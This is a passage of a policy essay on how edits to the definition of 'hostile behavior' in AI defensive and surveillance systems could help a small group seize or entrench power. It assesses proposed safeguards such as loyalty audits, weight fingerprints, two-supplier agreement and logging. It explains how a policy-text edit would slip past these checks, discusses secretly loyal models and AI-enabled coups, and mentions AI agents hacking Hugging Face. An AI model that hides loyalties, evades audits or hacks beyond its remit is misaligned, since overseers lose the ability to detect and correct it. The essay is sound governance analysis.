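5. Therefore those few people can use an edit to gain power or keep it.

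Premise 1 depends on what the editor wants. Forethought thinks a small group trying to overthrow a government would need AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as hacking and strategy, which it called "far beyond" the systems of April 2025. The gap has narrowed since then, at least in hacking, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. But the ability to break into a company is still far short of the ability to control an army. A leader already in office needs much less. Blocking opposition organizers' accounts for a week before a close election might be enough, and ordinary account controls can do that.

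Premise 2 often holds for existing systems, as the unauthorized edits to Grok's prompt and CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. It fails where a body outside the operator must approve what the system searches for or attacks, as in Germany and Japan.

How long an edit has to last for premise 3 depends on its purpose. If the chance that somebody reverses it on any given day is r, the chance that it survives for t days is

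(1 − r)^t

If an edit to the definition has a 50% chance of being reversed each day, it has a 12.5% chance of lasting three days and almost no chance of lasting 30. If the daily chance is 5%, the edit has an 86% chance of lasting three days and a 21% chance of lasting 30. Slow oversight may therefore stop a plan that takes months but do little to stop one that takes a weekend. The update behind Grok's antisemitic posts lasted 16 hours even though the posts were public, and a secret edit could last much longer.

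People may also notice an edit but be unable to stop it. In ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, another interview, Davidson warns that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed. If a court takes a year to rule on an edit, the operator may have replaced it with 20 others by then.

Premise 4 is false for many targets today. Enigma, for example, sued Malwarebytes and gave its customers a way around the block. Voters can remove governments, and workers can strike. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working if AI could replace the people taking part. A defensive system could weaken both sooner by cutting off the accounts, payments and messages that people use to organize.

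| Premise | Commercial security software | Xinjiang's policing platform | A largely automated military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enough to affect who holds power | Rarely, though it can ruin a company | Yes, with police and detention camps behind it | Yes |
| Few people can edit the definition | Often | Probably, but outsiders don't know who they are | Depends on the chain of command |
| An abusive edit lasts long enough | Sometimes | Yes | Nobody knows |
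| Targets can't respond | Usually false | Mostly true | True if the military doesn't need their cooperation |

The Xinjiang platform comes closest to meeting all four premises, but it still needed many officials to visit homes, search phones and run the camps. Commercial software needs very few people to operate, but it usually can't determine who governs a country. No known system combines the platform's power with the software's small staff. That combination would be the new danger, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect it from advanced AI.

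The premises also affect one another. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But an editor with a strong capability can use it against the journalists, lawyers and auditors who would otherwise expose the edit. If the truth of the first two premises raises the chance of each of the others to 80%, the chance that all four hold becomes 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 5.8%. These figures are illustrative, and the effect has a limit, because blocking every journalist in a country would attract attention.

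Davidson told AXRP that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States might be 10%, but he called the number "very made up", so it indicates little more than how worried he is. The estimate covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, whether or not it involves a trigger definition. He reasoned partly that a coup by a company might require two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40%, and then wondered whether he should go higher because a president could attempt one too.

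The host, Daniel Filan, objected that arms manufacturers have long made weapons that could overthrow governments, yet neither he nor Davidson could think of one that had used them for a coup. Davidson replied that these companies needed soldiers to operate the weapons, and that armies bought from several competing manufacturers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could remove the competition. Davidson's reply persuasively explains why the past may be a poor guide, but it also means the danger depends on two changes that governments could still prevent.

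Hadshar has since put more weight on gradual ways that power could become concentrated. She drew attention to them in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, saying that many people focus on deliberate seizures of power, such as military coups. The concern about gradual change applies to edit rights at least as well as the concern about coups does. A government could widen its definition of hostile behavior a little after each real attack without ever making a change that looked like a coup.

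### Attackers and the case for strong prevention

An operator that protects dissidents by weakening its defenses may help another small group take power. Forethought warns that once autonomous weapons are common, people with much better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some of the weapons and take control of the rest. If one company's AI designed most of the weapons, they might share software, and a few flaws could expose nearly all of them. Forethought therefore wants defenders to use powerful cyber tools to secure governments, militaries and AI companies before those tools spread. A defensive system that can't recognize a new attack until a committee finishes a long review would make such a takeover easier.

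The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader case for strong defenses in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Punishing offenders afterward wouldn't save civilization, because some people would destroy cities even at great harm to themselves. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this. If a future invention made destruction that easy, governments would have to stop people before they acted.

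Bostrom describes a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors what they do. If the AI detects "suspicious activity", it sends the recording to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the world for less than 1% of global GDP. AI and human overseers would monitor the officers for abuse. But the description doesn't specify what counts as suspicious or who decides, and the overseers would need to know both to recognize abuse.

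The system would also have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom suggests that after attackers had destroyed a few cities, the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. In a population of 8 billion with one plotter per million people, there would be 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even if the system caught every plotter, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.01% of everyone else. With a vague definition, or one that somebody had quietly widened, the system would exceed that limit almost at once.

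Bostrom himself warns that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, since there might be only hours or days to respond to a new threat. He acknowledges that even an unused system could make oppression more likely.

His argument is narrower than his example might suggest, because it supports only the ability to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Elsewhere he puts that majority at more than 99% of the population. Mass murder would meet that test, but using too much electricity or entering by the back door presumably wouldn't. Applying the test to the trigger definition would exclude most political targets, but it would protect very small minorities least. If a religious group made up 0.5% of a country,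 its worship would meet the 99% condition if everyone else strongly disapproved of it.

Bostrom's argument would allow one dominant country to impose such a system on the rest of the world in an emergency, and that country would presumably write the definition of hostile behavior. *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online post, quotes his conclusion that these considerations provide only a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh, so he doesn't claim to have shown that governments should build the system. A critical essay, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, calls his plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A reader replied that this misrepresents Bostrom, because he discusses the downsides and would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk. The reader is right about what Bostrom wrote, but acknowledging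 the risk doesn't reduce it.

### Definitions that nobody can change

An operator might lock the definition permanently to prevent dangerous edits. Whoever wrote the first version would then keep their influence over the system long after leaving office, and any mistakes they made would remain in the definition.

Filan raised a similar problem with Forethought's proposal that AI systems should follow the law. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally, which they might never have managed if every soldier and official had been an AI system that strictly enforced British law. Davidson agreed that a simple version of the rule could "lock in too much". He pointed out that a country that automates its military has to decide, perhaps without realizing it, what the military will do if a state such as California tries to leave. The people who write the rules for AI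 may make that decision decades before the crisis, instead of leaving it to human soldiers at the time.

A definition can also protect itself. Good security practice treats unauthorized tampering with a defensive system as hostile. Let E be the group of people with permission to edit the definition. The targets then include

{ x : x tries to change D and x is not in E }

This rule stops criminals from switching off the defenses. But if the members of E alone decide who may join them, a reformer who tries to take control of the definition away from them becomes a target of the system. A new government could win an election and find that the system treats its engineers as intruders. The law should therefore give control of E to an outside body, such as a parliament or court, and the system should accept a lawful transfer of control even if the current editors object.

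Bostrom describes the same danger in a world government. If followers of an extreme ideology captured it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and people would lose the chance to discover a system that worked better.

Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that AI systems could handle constitutional disputes by predicting how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. This approach would be more flexible than a fixed text, and the judges couldn't simply order the systems to support a coup. But someone would have to train the systems to recognize good faith, and would gain some of the power the proposal takes from the judges.

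### How far the proposed remedies help

Forethought recommends rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, wider sharing of AI capabilities, and buying from several independent suppliers. It designed these measures mainly to address hidden loyalties and exclusive access, and some work much better than others against an edit to the definition of hostile behavior.

The most useful of the proposed rules here is that government AI must not serve partisan interests. It applies to the purpose of an edit as well as its wording, so it could prohibit the clause about strikes even if the clause were lawful. The rule would be harder to enforce because, as Forethought acknowledges, defensive and offensive uses can look alike, and some abuse becomes visible only over many sessions. Forethought recommends keeping logs and checking them against each user's official duties. The logs would have to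 cover edits to the trigger definition as well as its use.

Leaders could still remove the rules. Forethought replies that a government can't unilaterally rewrite the terms on which a company supplies AI. Anthropic did keep its terms in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. Forethought argues more convincingly that some leaders might abuse a system only if doing so were easy, and that even removable safeguards would stop them from drifting into abuse.

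Loyalty audits help least, because auditors examine a model's weights, training data and code for signs of a hidden goal. Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights after training and checking that it never changes. An edit to policy text leaves the weights untouched, so the fingerprint would still match and the auditors would correctly report that the model had no secret loyalty. To catch the edit, they would also have to examine the definition and its history. Loyalty audits are still necessary because a secretly loyal model could ignore a good definition.

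Sharing capabilities helps if the people who receive them can also see the definition. A parliamentary committee with its own copy of the model could run a proposed edit on test cases and discover that it covered strikes, without relying on the government's experts. Hadshar told Qureshi that she was excited about giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. But access to the model wouldn't give the committee the right to stop the edit, and sharing the system's attack tools widely would let more people misuse them. Legislators mostly need to be able to test the definition, and they can do that without the attack tools.

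Buying from several suppliers protects against a secret loyalty in one company's model. Davidson proposed to AXRP that one company's AI might control a military robot while another's could shut it down. If both models must agree before a defensive system acts, its targets are

T = { x : f₁(x, P) = f₂(x, P) = hostile }

where f₁ and f₂ are the two models and P is the policy text. If only one model is secretly loyal, it can't add a target by itself. But both models read the same P. An official who changes it to P′ changes the instructions for both at once. To protect against an edit, the second model needs a policy that the first policy's author can't change. The arrangement also makes it easier to shield an attacker, since exempting the attacker from either policy is enough.

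Forethought points out that buying from several suppliers can also fail if they all use AI from the same company to design their products, because that company could compromise every product. Forethought proposes using AI from several independent companies in the design work as well. That becomes harder if the number of leading AI companies shrinks, as Forethought expects.

Some remedies also depend on definitions. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup. Somebody has to define a coup for these systems, and a president who feared losing power could include a general strike or a campaign to remove him from office. A leader who sincerely believed that a rival was planning a coup might do the same, and could give a respectable reason for it.
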